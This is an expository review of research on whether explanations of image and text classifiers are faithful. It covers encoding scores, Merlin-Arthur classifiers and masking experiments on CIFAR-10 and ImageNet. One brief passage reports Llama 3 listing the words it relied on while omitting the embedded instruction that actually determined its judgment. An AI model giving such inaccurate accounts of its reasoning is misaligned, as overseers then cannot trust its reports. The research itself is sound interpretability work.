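### The three-coin example

Puli and colleagues illustrate marginal encoding with three fair coins, a, b and c. The label matches a if c lands heads and b if c lands tails, in each case with probability 0.9. The explanation shows a when c is heads and b when c is tails, but never shows c.

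Suppose it shows that a is heads. Taken alone, this value is a modest clue. Half the time c is heads and the label matches a with probability 0.9. The other half, the label follows b, and a says nothing about it. So

P(y = heads | a = heads) = ½ · 0.9 + ½ · 0.5 = 0.7

But the program shows a only when c is heads, which means that

P(y = heads | a = heads, and the program chose a) = 0.9

The increase from 70% to 90% comes entirely from c, which the reader never sees. Someone who studied many of these explanations would conclude that a and b matter and c does not. Showing c along with the coin it picks would solve the problem, because the visible values would then support the full 90% and the choice of coin would add nothing to it.

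A sufficient region can omit c in the same way. Suppose a classifier answers with a if c is heads and with b if c is tails, and masked coins are set to tails. If b is heads and c is tails, b alone is enough for the answer "heads", because masking c leaves it at tails. The region then omits c, even though c is the reason the classifier used b. Under the every-filling definition, b alone would not be enough, because turning c to heads would make the classifier answer with a, which could be tails.

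Some classifiers are built to explain themselves by having a selector pick part of the input and a predictor answer from that part alone. The selected part can still omit the real reason for the answer, because the two are trained together and the selector can learn to signal the answer through its choice of what to pass on. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) gives a hypothetical example in which a selector that finds "very good" in a review passes on only "very", and the predictor gives the top score. The word "good" was crucial but is missing from the explanation. Running the whole system on "very" alone exposes the problem, because the score drops to neutral.

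*Hide&Seek* (2026) shows that L2X and INVASE, two well-known methods of this kind, can also leak information through "switch features". These are inputs that, like c, determine how the label depends on the other inputs.

### Which scores detect encoding

Puli and colleagues ask two things of a score. It detects encoding weakly if no encoding explanation can get the best possible score, and strongly if every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one. They tested four scores against these standards:

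| Score | What it rewards | Weak detection | Strong detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | Remaining inputs that predict the label poorly once the explanation is masked | No | No |
| FRESH, as they analyse it | The same, with the explanation removed instead of masked | No | No |
| EVAL-X | Shown values that predict the label well | Yes | No |
| STRIPE-X | The same, minus a penalty for encoding | Yes | Yes, if the penalty is large enough |

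The coins show why ROAR and FRESH fail. If c is heads and the explanation takes away a, the remaining coins are b and c. Coin b is irrelevant in this case, and c only says which coin to consult. The remaining coins predict nothing, so the encoding explanation gets a perfect score. (ROAR also retrains the classifier on masked inputs, which allows the new classifier to read label information from the mask itself.)

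EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues designed to catch encoding, uses only the probability of the label given the shown values:

EVAL-X = average of log P(y | x_S = a)

EVAL-X gives the encoding explanation a score of 0.9 · log 0.7 + 0.1 · log 0.3, or about −0.44. This is below the best possible score of about −0.33, which requires showing c as well. But the encoding explanation still scores higher than two explanations that encode nothing, one that always shows c alone (−0.69) and one that always shows a (−0.61).

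Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · I

Here I is the average information that the choice of S adds about the label once the values are known, and α is the weight of the penalty. For the coins, I is about 0.10, so their α of 20 lowers the encoding explanation's score to about −2.5. But this strong penalty also makes STRIPE-X rank an explanation that always shows c, which avoids encoding but is useless for predicting the label, above one that shows the relevant coin every time.

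They also tested the scores on images made of four patches, two coloured and two showing a cat or a dog. The colour determined which animal patch supplied the label. EVAL-X gave −0.41 to an encoding explanation that showed only the relevant animal and hid the colour, and −0.61 to a non-encoding explanation that always showed the bottom-right patch. STRIPE-X reversed the order, giving −0.87 to the encoding explanation and −0.61 to the non-encoding one.

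REAL-X, an explainer that Jethani and colleagues developed to avoid encoding, was then allowed to select one patch per image. In every image, it showed the relevant animal and hid the colour. No single patch could have shown both, so the size limit made a complete explanation impossible. Preferring the smallest sufficient region also favours leaving out an input like the colour.

Encoding can happen unintentionally. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, a language model, to judge film reviews and list every word it had based its judgment on. Some reviews ended with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that really described the film but not the instruction that determined which adjective that was.

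Hsia and colleagues had earlier claimed that even EVAL-X was easy to fool. They took a classifier's label for a review and, without using the classifier again, highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. With ten words, the evaluator was right 84% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on complete reviews. They counted only a drop of more than 10% as detection, so this explanation went undetected. With one word, the evaluator was right only 62% of the time, which counted as detection.

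This is consistent with the proof that EVAL-X detects encoding weakly, because the proof concerns exact probabilities and the best possible score, whereas Hsia and colleagues used trained evaluators and accepted scores somewhat below the best. STRIPE-X also relies on estimated probabilities, and Puli and colleagues warn that bad estimates can make its scores misleading. In their example, an explanation made of pure noise gets the top EVAL-X score when the evaluator is faulty.

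### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) train a classifier under conditions that make encoding risky, instead of scoring explanations afterwards. The names come from a type of interactive proof in theoretical computer science. Arthur is a classifier that sees only a selected part of each image and may answer "Don't know". Merlin selects parts that help Arthur find the right class, and Morgana selects parts meant to make him choose the wrong one. Arthur doesn't know which of them made the selection.

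Their example uses pictures of boats and islands that all contain sea and sky. Merlin could show the sea for every boat and the sky for every island, and Arthur would always be right even though neither feature distinguishes the classes. Morgana can then fool Arthur by showing him the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur's best defence is to answer "Don't know" to both sea and sky, which forces Merlin to show the boat or the island.

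The same defence works against the coin code. If Arthur repeats the coin he sees, he is right 90% of the time when Merlin chooses which coin to show. But in 55% of cases at least one of a and b has the wrong side up, and Morgana can show him that coin.

Two error rates summarise the game. The completeness error ε_c is how often Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's selection, and the soundness error ε_s is how often Morgana gets him to name the wrong one, each measured in the class where it is worst. Wäldchen and colleagues use these errors to bound the precision of Merlin's features. This is the average probability that another image containing the same feature belongs to the same class. They prove that

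precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α) ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α) ε_s / B)

B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller one. Here α is Morgana's success rate relative to Merlin's on images where a convincing feature exists. If Morgana is much worse at searching than Merlin, a low soundness error means little.

The remaining quantity, the asymmetric feature correlation κ, is large when a set of features is spread over many images in one class but concentrated in a few in the other. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example in which κ is 6. In one class, six pictures each show a different fish, and a seventh shows six fruits. In the other, six pictures each show one of those fruits, and a seventh shows all six fish. Merlin can show a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and the code fails only for the two pictures with six objects. Yet each individual fish appears once in each class, so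 its precision is 0.5, no better than chance.

If both errors are 5%, the two classes are equally common and Morgana is as capable as Merlin, the bound guarantees a precision of 0.90 at κ = 1. The guarantee falls to 0.61 at κ = 10 and to 0.44 at κ = 20, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A precision of 0.90 means that the features convey at least 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to tell the classes apart, while a precision of 0.61 guarantees only about 0.03 bits.

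Nobody can currently calculate κ for a realistic dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that κ and α are moderate, and suspect that Merlin would struggle to find the feature sets that make κ large. They prove that κ is at most the number of possible features per image, which is roughly the number of pixels if the features are rectangular cutouts of a fixed size. But sufficient regions are arbitrary sets of pixels, and the number of possible sets doubles with each added pixel, so the limit is too large to be useful. The theory also assumes two classes and one correct class for each image.

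On pairs of handwritten digits, the bound stayed below the measured precision, as it should. It was close for large selections but much too low for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to stop identifying one of the two classes.

The method performed well against deliberate concealment. Wäldchen and colleagues trained a system on census records to accept only men. Merlin could show one feature per person and was penalised for revealing the person's sex. When Morgana played no part in training, Merlin learned to show education for men and working hours for women, so the system kept discriminating without revealing it. When training required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to showing the person's sex. A heavier penalty stopped that, but Arthur's accuracy then fell to 45% and the discrimination ended.

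These guarantees apply only to a classifier trained this way, so they don't show whether a region found for an existing network is faithful.

### From pixels to concepts

Selections of pixels don't scale well to realistic photographs. In *Neural Concept Verifier* (2026, first released in 2025), Turan, Asadulla and colleagues trained the pixel version on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Arthur was given 32 pixels of each CIFAR-100 image, about 3%, and 1,000 pixels of each ImageNet photograph, about 2%. Arthur classified only 15% of the CIFAR-100 images and 35% of the ImageNet images correctly, whereas ordinary networks given every pixel reached 81% and 76%. Soundness was above 96% on both datasets, but an Arthur that always answered "Don't know" would score 100%.

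These fractions are similar to the ones that suffice for ordinary classifiers, but the experiment is too weak to show that such small regions contain little real evidence. Training three networks against one another is unstable, and Arthur began as a smaller network than the ones used for comparison.

Turan and colleagues solve this by letting Merlin and Morgana select concepts. For photographs, a frozen network called CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions, scores each image against a vocabulary of 10,000 concepts. Merlin or Morgana then picks 32, and Arthur sees only those scores. Arthur correctly classified 83% of the CIFAR-100 images and 67% of the ImageNet photographs, and soundness was above 99.9% on both.

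However, the guarantee became harder to use, because estimating precision requires the same selection to appear in many images, which almost never happens with 32 finely graded scores. Turan and colleagues therefore did not calculate the bound, and describe the theory as motivation for their criterion. They also had to treat each class as a separate two-class problem, so the theory does not directly cover Arthur's final choice among all classes. The explanation also starts from the concept scores and does not show which pixels CLIP used to produce them.

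### Faithful explanations of shortcuts

Suppose every melanoma photograph in a collection includes a ruler and no benign mole photograph does. Merlin can show the ruler for each melanoma, and Morgana can never find one in a picture of a benign mole. For melanoma, both errors are zero and the ruler's precision is 1, so the explanation is faithful even though the classifier is using a shortcut.

Wäldchen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Morgana prevents Merlin from creating correlations through his selection, but correlations already in the data remain. In the census experiment, they had to remove marital status and relationship because both are so closely tied to sex that Merlin could have used them to reveal it. They also prove that any feature Merlin uses is either informative or misrepresented in the dataset, and the ruler would be a case of misrepresentation.

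Turan and colleagues tested this with computer-generated scenes in which, for example, grey cubes were associated with one class during training but not in the final test. When every training image contained the shortcut, their system was right 99.4% of the time while the shortcut held and 94.2% once it was gone. It lost 5.2 percentage points, compared with 3.7 for a similar concept-based network trained without Merlin and Morgana. When 5% of the training images were free of the shortcut, their system lost 0.7 points and the other network lost 2.3. The game helped once some images contradicted the shortcut, because Morgana could use those images.

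Camburu distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its correctness, by which she means whether it gives a valid argument for the answer. If a classifier relies on a ruler in the image, a faithful explanation of its answer is therefore incorrect. Dembinsky and colleagues found that making explanations look more sensible does not necessarily fix the classifier.

Extra material in an explanation can hide a shortcut. In another of Camburu's examples, a classifier has learned to rate any beer review positive if it contains the word "bottle". If the explanation also includes words of praise that the classifier didn't need, a reader will probably think those words are the reason for the rating. A minimal explanation would contain only "bottle", and the reader could see at once that something was wrong.

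## Masking experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The idea that a small sufficient region is a warning sign comes mainly from the overinterpretation paper by Carter and colleagues, first released in 2020 and published in 2021. They studied convolutional networks that were standard at the time, so their measurements may not apply to newer ones. They trained three networks (ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16) on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes that include airplanes, ships and birds. For the ImageNet photographs, they relied mostly on Inception v3, which others had already trained.

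### Backward selection step by step

For CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues used their 2019 procedure, which works backwards from the full image. We can follow it by hand on the earlier four-pixel classifier, which answers "yes" if 3x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ − 2x₄ is above 0. Pixels 1 and 2 are bright, pixels 3 and 4 are dark, and the fill value is dark.

1. The program tries masking each pixel separately. Masking pixel 3 or 4 leaves the score at 4, masking pixel 2 lowers it to 3, and masking pixel 1 lowers it to 1. Pixels 3 and 4 are tied, so the program needs a rule for ties. Suppose it masks pixel 3 permanently.
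2. It tries the three remaining pixels. Masking pixel 4 still costs nothing, so that goes next.
3. Masking pixel 2 would leave a score of 3 and masking pixel 1 a score of 1, so the program masks pixel 2 and then, last of all, pixel 1.
4. It restores the pixels in reverse order. Pixel 1 alone gives a confidence of 0.95. With a threshold of 0.9, the search ends there and returns {1}. With a threshold of 0.98, it also has to restore pixel 2.

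The search masks every pixel and then goes back because the confidence can fall below the threshold and recover as more pixels are masked. A search that stopped at the first fall would return too large a region.

Carter and colleagues proved in 2019 that the procedure returns a region from which no single pixel can be removed without the confidence falling below the threshold. Suppose the region has 20 pixels. When the procedure went from 20 to 19, it masked the pixel that mattered least, and the confidence still fell below the threshold. Masking any of the other 19 would have lowered the confidence at least as much. The region is also the smallest sufficient one the procedure passed through, although a smaller one may exist that it never tried.

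A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so one search takes about 525,000 runs of the network. Carter and colleagues report that a search took 30 to 60 seconds. Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so the same search would need about 4 billion runs.

### The faster search for ImageNet

Their solution, Batched Gradient SIS, avoids testing the pixels one by one. Write M for the mask, with 0 for a visible pixel and 1 for a masked one. The program calculates the gradient

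∇_M f(x ⊙ (1 − M))

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, so that masked pixels become zero. The gradient estimates, for all pixels at once, how the confidence would change if each were masked very slightly. The program masks the 100 pixels with the highest values, meaning those whose masking should raise the confidence most or lower it least. It then recalculates the gradient and repeats. When nothing is left, it restores the blocks of 100 in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold. This takes about 900 gradient calculations per photograph, and a batch of 32 photographs took one to two minutes.

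The approximation is imperfect because the gradient estimates the effect of changing pixels slightly, but the program replaces them completely. Replacing a hundred pixels together may also make the region insufficient, even if replacing any one of them would not. The program checks that the final region meets the threshold, so the region is sufficient, but it may be larger than necessary, and the guarantee about single pixels no longer holds.

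### Results on CIFAR-10

Carter and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 0.99 and replaced hidden pixels with the dataset average. They searched only the test images that the network had classified with at least that confidence, between 7,829 and 9,048 of the 10,000 depending on the network. The minimal sufficient regions averaged 22 to 26 pixels, and most looked like scattered dots.

In a second test, they kept the top-ranked 5% of pixels (51 of them) in every test image, regardless of the network's confidence. For comparison, they repeated the test with a random 5%.

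| Network | Average minimal region | Accuracy on full images | Accuracy on its own 5% subsets | Accuracy on random 5% subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 2.4% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 2.5% | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 2.2% | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

A network that gave every image the same answer would score 10%, because the ten classes are equally common. These networks therefore had no general ability to classify images that are 95% blank. This is evidence against reading their small regions as a sign of robustness, at least to masking in general.

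The near-perfect match between accuracy on full images and on selected subsets is weaker evidence than it seems. The search selects pixels that maintain the network's confidence in its original prediction. If it always succeeded, the network would make the same predictions on the subsets, including the wrong ones, and the two accuracies would be identical. The networks were also slightly more confident on the subsets than on the full images, by 0.012 to 0.035 on average, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign of severe overinterpretation. But we should expect some increase, because a search that always masks the pixel whose removal reduces confidence least also removes pixels that were lowering it.

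It is still remarkable that 51 pixels can preserve the answer for almost every image, since the random subsets show that this isn't easy. Carter and colleagues also found that new networks could learn the classes from such subsets alone, and took this as evidence that the pixels contain real statistical patterns of the dataset.

The exact fraction depends on how a network's confidence is calibrated. Carter and colleagues recalibrated their networks with temperature scaling, which adjusts the class probabilities to match the actual accuracy more closely but doesn't change which class comes first. The average region grew from 2.4% to 2.9% of the image for ResNet20 and from 2.5% to 3.5% for ResNet18. For VGG16 it grew from 2.2% to 8.3%, but only 23 images still reached a confidence of 0.99. Some of the growth may come from the change in which images reached that threshold. Recalibration didn't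 change how the networks processed the images, so a difference of one or two percentage points between networks is weak evidence about whether they are right for the right reasons.

### Results on ImageNet

With a threshold of 0.9, Inception v3 needed 9.14% of the image on average, or about 8,200 pixels. The average for each class ranged from 1.1% for "bearskin" (a tall fur hat) and 1.4% for "wallet" to 28% for "trolleybus" and 40% for "English foxhound".

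The location of the regions worried Carter and colleagues more. For a pizza, the region was mostly the edge of the plate and the table. For a giant panda it included bamboo, and for a traffic light and a street sign it was sky. Across a random sample of 1,000 photographs, the regions' pixels were concentrated along the borders, although the object is usually near the centre. They concluded that the network relied heavily on backgrounds and might, for example, do badly on other round things on tables.

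The pizza photograph supports only the claim that the plate and table are sufficient for the pizza classification under this mask. The pizza itself might also have been sufficient. Finding out whether Inception v3 would classify a plate of pancakes as pizza would require testing it on a photograph of one.

The networks also differed in how much accuracy they lost. When Carter and colleagues kept only the top-ranked 10% of each photograph's pixels, Inception v3's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 73.9%, while ResNet50's fell from 76.1% to 45.1%. With 20% of the pixels, ResNet50 reached 68.4%. With a random 10%, both networks scored below 1%.

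The right class was among Inception v3's five highest-scoring classes 93.5% of the time on full photographs and 83.4% of the time on the 10% subsets. This drop of 10 percentage points was larger than the 3-point drop in accuracy for the top answer, which was all the search had tried to preserve.

### The human test

To test whether people could recognize images from the pixels, Carter and colleagues asked four volunteers to classify 100 CIFAR-10 images, ten from each class. The networks had classified every image correctly with at least 99% confidence. The volunteers saw the images with 5% of their pixels, then 30%, then 50%, in shuffled order within each round.

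| Pixels kept | Average human accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19.2% |
| 30% | 40.0% |
| 50% | 68.2% |

Carter and colleagues cite earlier research in which people scored about 94% on the full images. They suggest that the volunteers did better than chance on the 5% subsets because colours offer hints, such as blue for an airplane, a ship or a bird.

The gap between 19% and the networks' 92% or more is too large to explain by there being only four volunteers. But the comparison favours the networks, because the search chose the pixels for them, not for people. The volunteers also had no practice with masked images. The test did not include random subsets, so we don't know whether people found the selected pixels any less meaningful than others. Since the volunteers saw the same 100 images three times, some of the improvement could come from familiarity. The subsets came from earlier versions of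 the three networks, although Carter and colleagues say those behaved similarly.

### Are larger regions more meaningful?

Human accuracy rose with the number of visible pixels (R² = 0.94, where 1 is a perfect straight-line fit). Carter and colleagues infer that larger pixel subsets contain more meaningful content, and that a model with larger sufficient subsets presumably overinterprets less.

The second step doesn't follow. The volunteers saw nested subsets, each containing all the pixels of the smaller ones, and adding pixels to a picture can hardly make it less recognisable. But the minimal regions of two different networks are not nested. One network may need 3% of an image, all of it on the animal's face, while another needs 10%, all of it grass.

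The region sizes don't match either. The volunteers' accuracy rose as the visible share of the image grew from 5% to 50%, but nearly all the average regions on CIFAR-10 were below 5%, where people recognise very little. A region that grows from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image probably remains as meaningless to people as before. Carter and colleagues describe even the larger regions of their recalibrated networks as semantically meaningless.

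They make a separate argument based on size, which is that within the same network, regions were larger for correct answers than for wrong ones. They explicitly draw no conclusions from comparing networks, because the networks' confidence scores are on different scales.

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, briefly retrained vision transformers so that heat maps of what mattered to the answer covered more of the object and less of the background. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.8 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, and 5.0 on ObjectNet, which shows objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. These gains give some support to the view that using more of the object is better. But the training penalised heat maps nearly seven times as heavily for highlighting the background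 as for missing the object, so the gains may have come mostly from the background penalty. Heat maps are also not the same as sufficient regions.

### How much the search determines the region

A pixel subset chosen for one network rarely worked for another. Carter and colleagues took the 5% pixel subsets chosen for one ResNet18, which that network classified with 94.8% accuracy, and tested three other networks on them. A second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting values, classified 25.8% correctly, ResNet20 29.2% and VGG16 27.5%. These accuracies are well above the 10% for random pixels, so the subsets contained a little information that other networks could use.

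Their explanation is that the dataset contains many patterns that predict the classes, and each network learns its own selection. Alternatively, the search may find peculiarities in how one network responds to mostly blank images, which would differ between networks even if they all used the same features of complete photographs. The transfer test alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

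In their 2019 paper, Carter and colleagues had already found poor transfer in a case where the regions did make sense. They compared two networks that recognised the handwritten digit 4. The convolutional network's regions were short, connected strokes, while a simpler network's were spread across the whole digit, and neither network usually recognised the digit from the other's regions. So poor transfer doesn't imply that a region is meaningless.

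The search method also affects where the selected pixels are. When Carter and colleagues ran the gradient search on CIFAR-10, removing one pixel at a time, it selected pixels mostly near the edges, whereas the original search had produced a different pattern for the same networks. They argue that overinterpretation doesn't depend on the search, because both sets of regions are sufficient and look equally meaningless. This reasonably defends the claim that such regions exist, but it doesn't justify treating their location as the part of the image the network relies on.

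This matters most for ImageNet, where the border pattern came from the gradient search. That method had favoured edges on CIFAR-10, and nobody could run the original search on full-size photographs to check. Kelly and colleagues used a search that starts with large blocks and got an average of about 24% for a version of Inception v3, compared with 9% here, although they only required the original class to come first. Their sample included photographs the network was less sure about, which may explain part of the difference. They also report that the regions their search tool finds are almost always inside the object or overlap it. The search method will tend to affect the shape of the regions, because starting with blocks favours compact regions and removing scattered pixels favours scattered ones.

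ResNet20's subsets on CIFAR-10 were concentrated along the bottom edge of the image, but this pattern turned out to be an artefact. Carter and colleagues suspected that it arose because the program always broke ties in the same way. They added a tiny amount of random noise to the network's outputs to break ties at random, repeated the search three times on 1,000 images, and found that the pixels were now closer to the centre.

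Chefer and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection, which is that the gradient search can also find pixels that support wrong labels. They ran it on a vision transformer with randomly chosen wrong labels, and in four photographs it found small sets of pixels that the network assigned to those labels with more than 90% confidence. The network had not assigned those labels to the full photographs, so the pixels can't have led it to do so. If the search can find such pixels for nearly any label, finding some for the right label doesn't show that the network used them.

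This small demonstration used one type of network and doesn't refute the whole study. Carter and colleagues distinguish their regions from adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network, because the pixels in their regions are unmodified. But more than 90% of the image has been replaced, and choosing which pixels to replace gives the search a lot of freedom. A useful control would compare the size of the regions for the network's real answer with the size of those for wrong labels. If the real answer needed far fewer pixels, its region would be more credible as a reason.

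### Faithful explanations that look like nonsense

Carter and colleagues expected the complaint that scattered dots explain nothing. They answer that a method for diagnosing faults should not favour explanations that look sensible to people. If a network relies on meaningless dots, a faithful explanation has to show them, and a method that highlights the whole panda instead would mislead its users.

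Their 2019 paper offers some evidence for this. People had marked the sentences that described the aroma in a set of beer reviews. When Carter and colleagues gave a text classifier only those sentences, its rating often changed, so it must have been using other parts of many reviews. For those reviews, an explanation that matched the human markings would have been plausible but unfaithful.

The same paper shows that the method can find meaningful patterns where the network has learned them. Carter and colleagues applied it to 422 networks that predict whether a certain protein will bind to a stretch of DNA. Biologists already know which short sequences many of these proteins recognise, and the regions the method found matched those sequences more closely than the explanations from the other methods tested. But a stretch of DNA is a much smaller input than a photograph, so the search has far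 fewer chances to find accidental patterns.

Their argument shows that a strange-looking region may be faithful, but it gives no reason to believe that a particular one is. The experiment with wrong labels shows why each case needs its own test.

### Robust networks, ensembles and input dropout

Other researchers had suggested that networks trained to resist adversarial examples rely on more meaningful features. Carter and colleagues examined one such network for CIFAR-10 and found that its sufficient regions also looked like nonsense. They support this with example images rather than a measurement across the test set.

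Carter and colleagues recommend two remedies, both of which increased the size of the regions. The first is an ensemble, a group of networks whose scores are averaged. An ensemble of five ResNet18 networks was 96.1% accurate, compared with 95.2% for a single network. They think accuracy and region size both increased because the ensemble has to find several independent signals at once.

That explanation also shows why region size is a poor measure of improvement. Suppose each of five networks answers "ship" because of a different meaningless set of 25 pixels. The ensemble might then need all 125 pixels, a region five times larger but no more meaningful. Averaging also changes the confidence scores, which was the reason they gave for not comparing region sizes between networks.

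The second remedy is input dropout, which sets a random 20% of the pixels to zero in both training and testing. It lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by 1 to 3 percentage points, but raised it on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with noise, blur and other corruptions. ResNet20's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 69.4% to 75.5%, ResNet18's from 75.1% to 80.4%, and VGG16's from 74.1% to 80.4%.

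The regions are larger even though training with missing pixels might be expected to make smaller ones sufficient. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a small fraction mainly reflects tolerance of masking. However, dropout may have enlarged the regions directly. If it was also active during the search, a region of 24 essential pixels would survive intact only about 0.5% of the time, so the network would need extra pixels. Part of the gain in accuracy could come from dropout's resemblance to some of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, such as noise.

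### Newer networks

In the original study, Carter and colleagues ran the gradient search on only one vision transformer, which was 83.9% accurate on ImageNet, and presented an example in which it too seems to overinterpret. Later researchers have studied newer networks, but they changed the search, the fill value or the threshold, so none of their results is a direct replication.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) reports even smaller regions that look much more sensible. Its method, SEAMS, gradually adjusts a mask to show as little of the image as possible while keeping the network's output close to the original. It replaces the hidden pixels with a mixture of a heavily blurred copy and a distorted copy of the same photograph. On ten ImageNet photographs, two sizes of vision transformer and two of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, needed only 1%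 to 1.7% of the pixels. When the blurred copy filled in the rest of the image, the networks gave the original class an average probability between 0.85 and 0.96. The masks were compact and generally lay on the object.

The blurred copy contributed to the high probabilities. When Trędowicz and colleagues replaced it with plain grey, the average probability for one of the vision transformers fell from 0.93 to 0.68. For a photograph of a spaniel, the probability fell from 0.93 to 0.34. A blurred photograph still shows roughly where things are and what colour they are, so 1% of the pixels plus a blur contains much more than 1% of the information.

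Some of the regions are small for a harmless reason. In a photograph of a basket of strawberries, the mask tends to keep only one or a few of them, because the network, like a person, doesn't need the rest to recognize strawberries.

As in the older study, the regions differed between networks. Masks for the small vision transformer and the small ConvNeXt had an overlap score of 0.13. When Trędowicz and colleagues repeated the search on the same network from different random starts, the score was about 0.6, so chance variation in the search explains only part of the difference between networks.

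Yet these masks transferred much better than the CIFAR-10 subsets had. Trędowicz and colleagues call it circular to test a mask on the network that produced it, so they also tested each mask on the other network. They kept 10% of the pixels in 100 photographs and filled in the rest by blending neighbouring pixels:

| Pixels kept | Probability on the vision transformer | Probability on ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
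| Mask from the vision transformer | 58.8% | 53.6% |
| Mask from ConvNeXt | 60.3% | 67.7% |
| Random scattered pixels | 51.6% | 43.9% |

On the other network, the masks kept most of their effect, but they beat random pixels by only 9 to 10 percentage points. Random pixels did well because they were spread evenly, so the blending could reconstruct much of the photograph. In the 2021 experiments, where a constant value replaced the hidden pixels, both ImageNet networks had an accuracy below 1% when shown a random 10% of the pixels.

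## Tests of the masking method: fill values, retraining and mask leakage

A mostly blank photograph is unlike the images the classifier was trained on, so the classifier's answer may depend as much on the blanking as on the remaining pixels. Researchers have tested this by changing the fill value and by training new networks on masked images.

### How the fill value changes the result

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces an example in which researchers removed parts of a photograph of a flatworm. ResNet-50 gave a wrong answer, such as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", whether they removed the parts that mattered most to it, the parts that mattered least, or random ones. Blanked patches look a little like a crossword, so the network was probably responding to the pattern of the mask. A small vision transformer either kept its original answer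 or gave another label that fit the visible parts.

The example comes from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, which attributes the difference to how the networks process an image. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and needs a value at every position. A vision transformer processes a set of patch tokens, so a researcher can leave out the hidden patches without using a fill value. However, the remaining tokens still carry their positions, which reveal which patches are missing.

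The fill value also changes the fraction needed. A search for minimal sufficient regions on ImageNet photographs, run once with a heavily blurred copy as the fill and once with grey, gave these average sizes:

| Network | Patches needed, blurred fill | Patches needed, grey fill |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (older convolutional network) | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T (newer convolutional network) | 6.1 | 7.0 |
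| LeViT-256 (transformer trained to imitate another network) | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.0 | 7.0 |

Three of the four networks needed 5% to 15% more patches with the grey fill than with the blurred fill, as we would expect if a blurred copy still supplies some information. Swin-T needed fewer. It had the largest regions of the four with the blurred fill, but with grey it was level with ConvNeXt-T. Chance differences in training are unlikely to explain this, since Swin-T's average varied by less than a tenth of a patch between training runs. Grey may also weaken the evidence for competing classes, which would let Swin-T become confident with fewer patches.

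The grey fill also made the regions more fragile. On average, 980 smaller combinations of patches kept at least 80% of ConvNeXt-T's original confidence with the blurred fill, compared with 81 with the grey fill.

A more realistic fill may not be more neutral. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) compared three fills on CIFAR-10 in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They ranked each image's pixels with a heat-map method, kept the highest-ranked ones, and filled in the rest with the dataset mean, a blend of neighbouring pixels, or content from a network trained to complete images. The classifier was 84.5% accurate on full images.

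| Pixels kept | Accuracy, mean fill | Accuracy, blended fill | Accuracy, generated fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.6% | 81.0% | 77.5% |
| 10% | 46.7% | 56.7% | 33.0% |

Generated content worked well when half the pixels were visible but was the worst fill when only a tenth were. Rong and colleagues note that the generator can invent features, such as new patterns on a dog's coat, and that it produces artefacts when too much of the image is missing. These figures are accuracies for a fixed share of pixels, not the fraction needed for a given answer. But if the same 10% of pixels can give 33% or 57% accuracy depending on the fill, the fraction needed must also depend heavily on the fill.

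### Remove and retrain

Instead of looking for a harmless fill value, researchers can train a network to expect one. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that a fill value is uninformative only to a network that has learned to treat it that way. They proposed a test called remove and retrain, or ROAR, for methods that rank pixels by importance:

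1. Train a classifier and use the method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of each image, from 10% to 90%, with the dataset mean.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results. The further accuracy falls, the better the ranking.

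Retraining recovered most of the accuracy lost to masking. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, and the original network had failed mainly because the altered images were unfamiliar.

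They also showed how a test without retraining can mislead. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which were informative, and ranked the useless ones as most important. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the supposedly important features, so the worst possible ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed all 12 useless features and started removing the informative ones.

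Three popular ways of ranking pixels did no better than chance on real photographs in this test. Hooker and colleagues also tried the reverse, keep and retrain, where only the top-ranked pixels are kept, and all the methods scored within a narrow range. Keep and retrain is the version that corresponds to sufficient regions, but a good score on it is weak evidence that the ranking is good, because it is easy to keep enough pixels for a new network to learn from.

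### Carter and colleagues' retraining results

Carter and colleagues found that networks could be highly confident when shown only a few scattered pixels. Neural networks are often overconfident, so this might have been an artifact of the confidence scores, and they used keep and retrain to check. They reasoned that if new networks could learn the classes from those pixels, the pixels must contain a real statistical signal.

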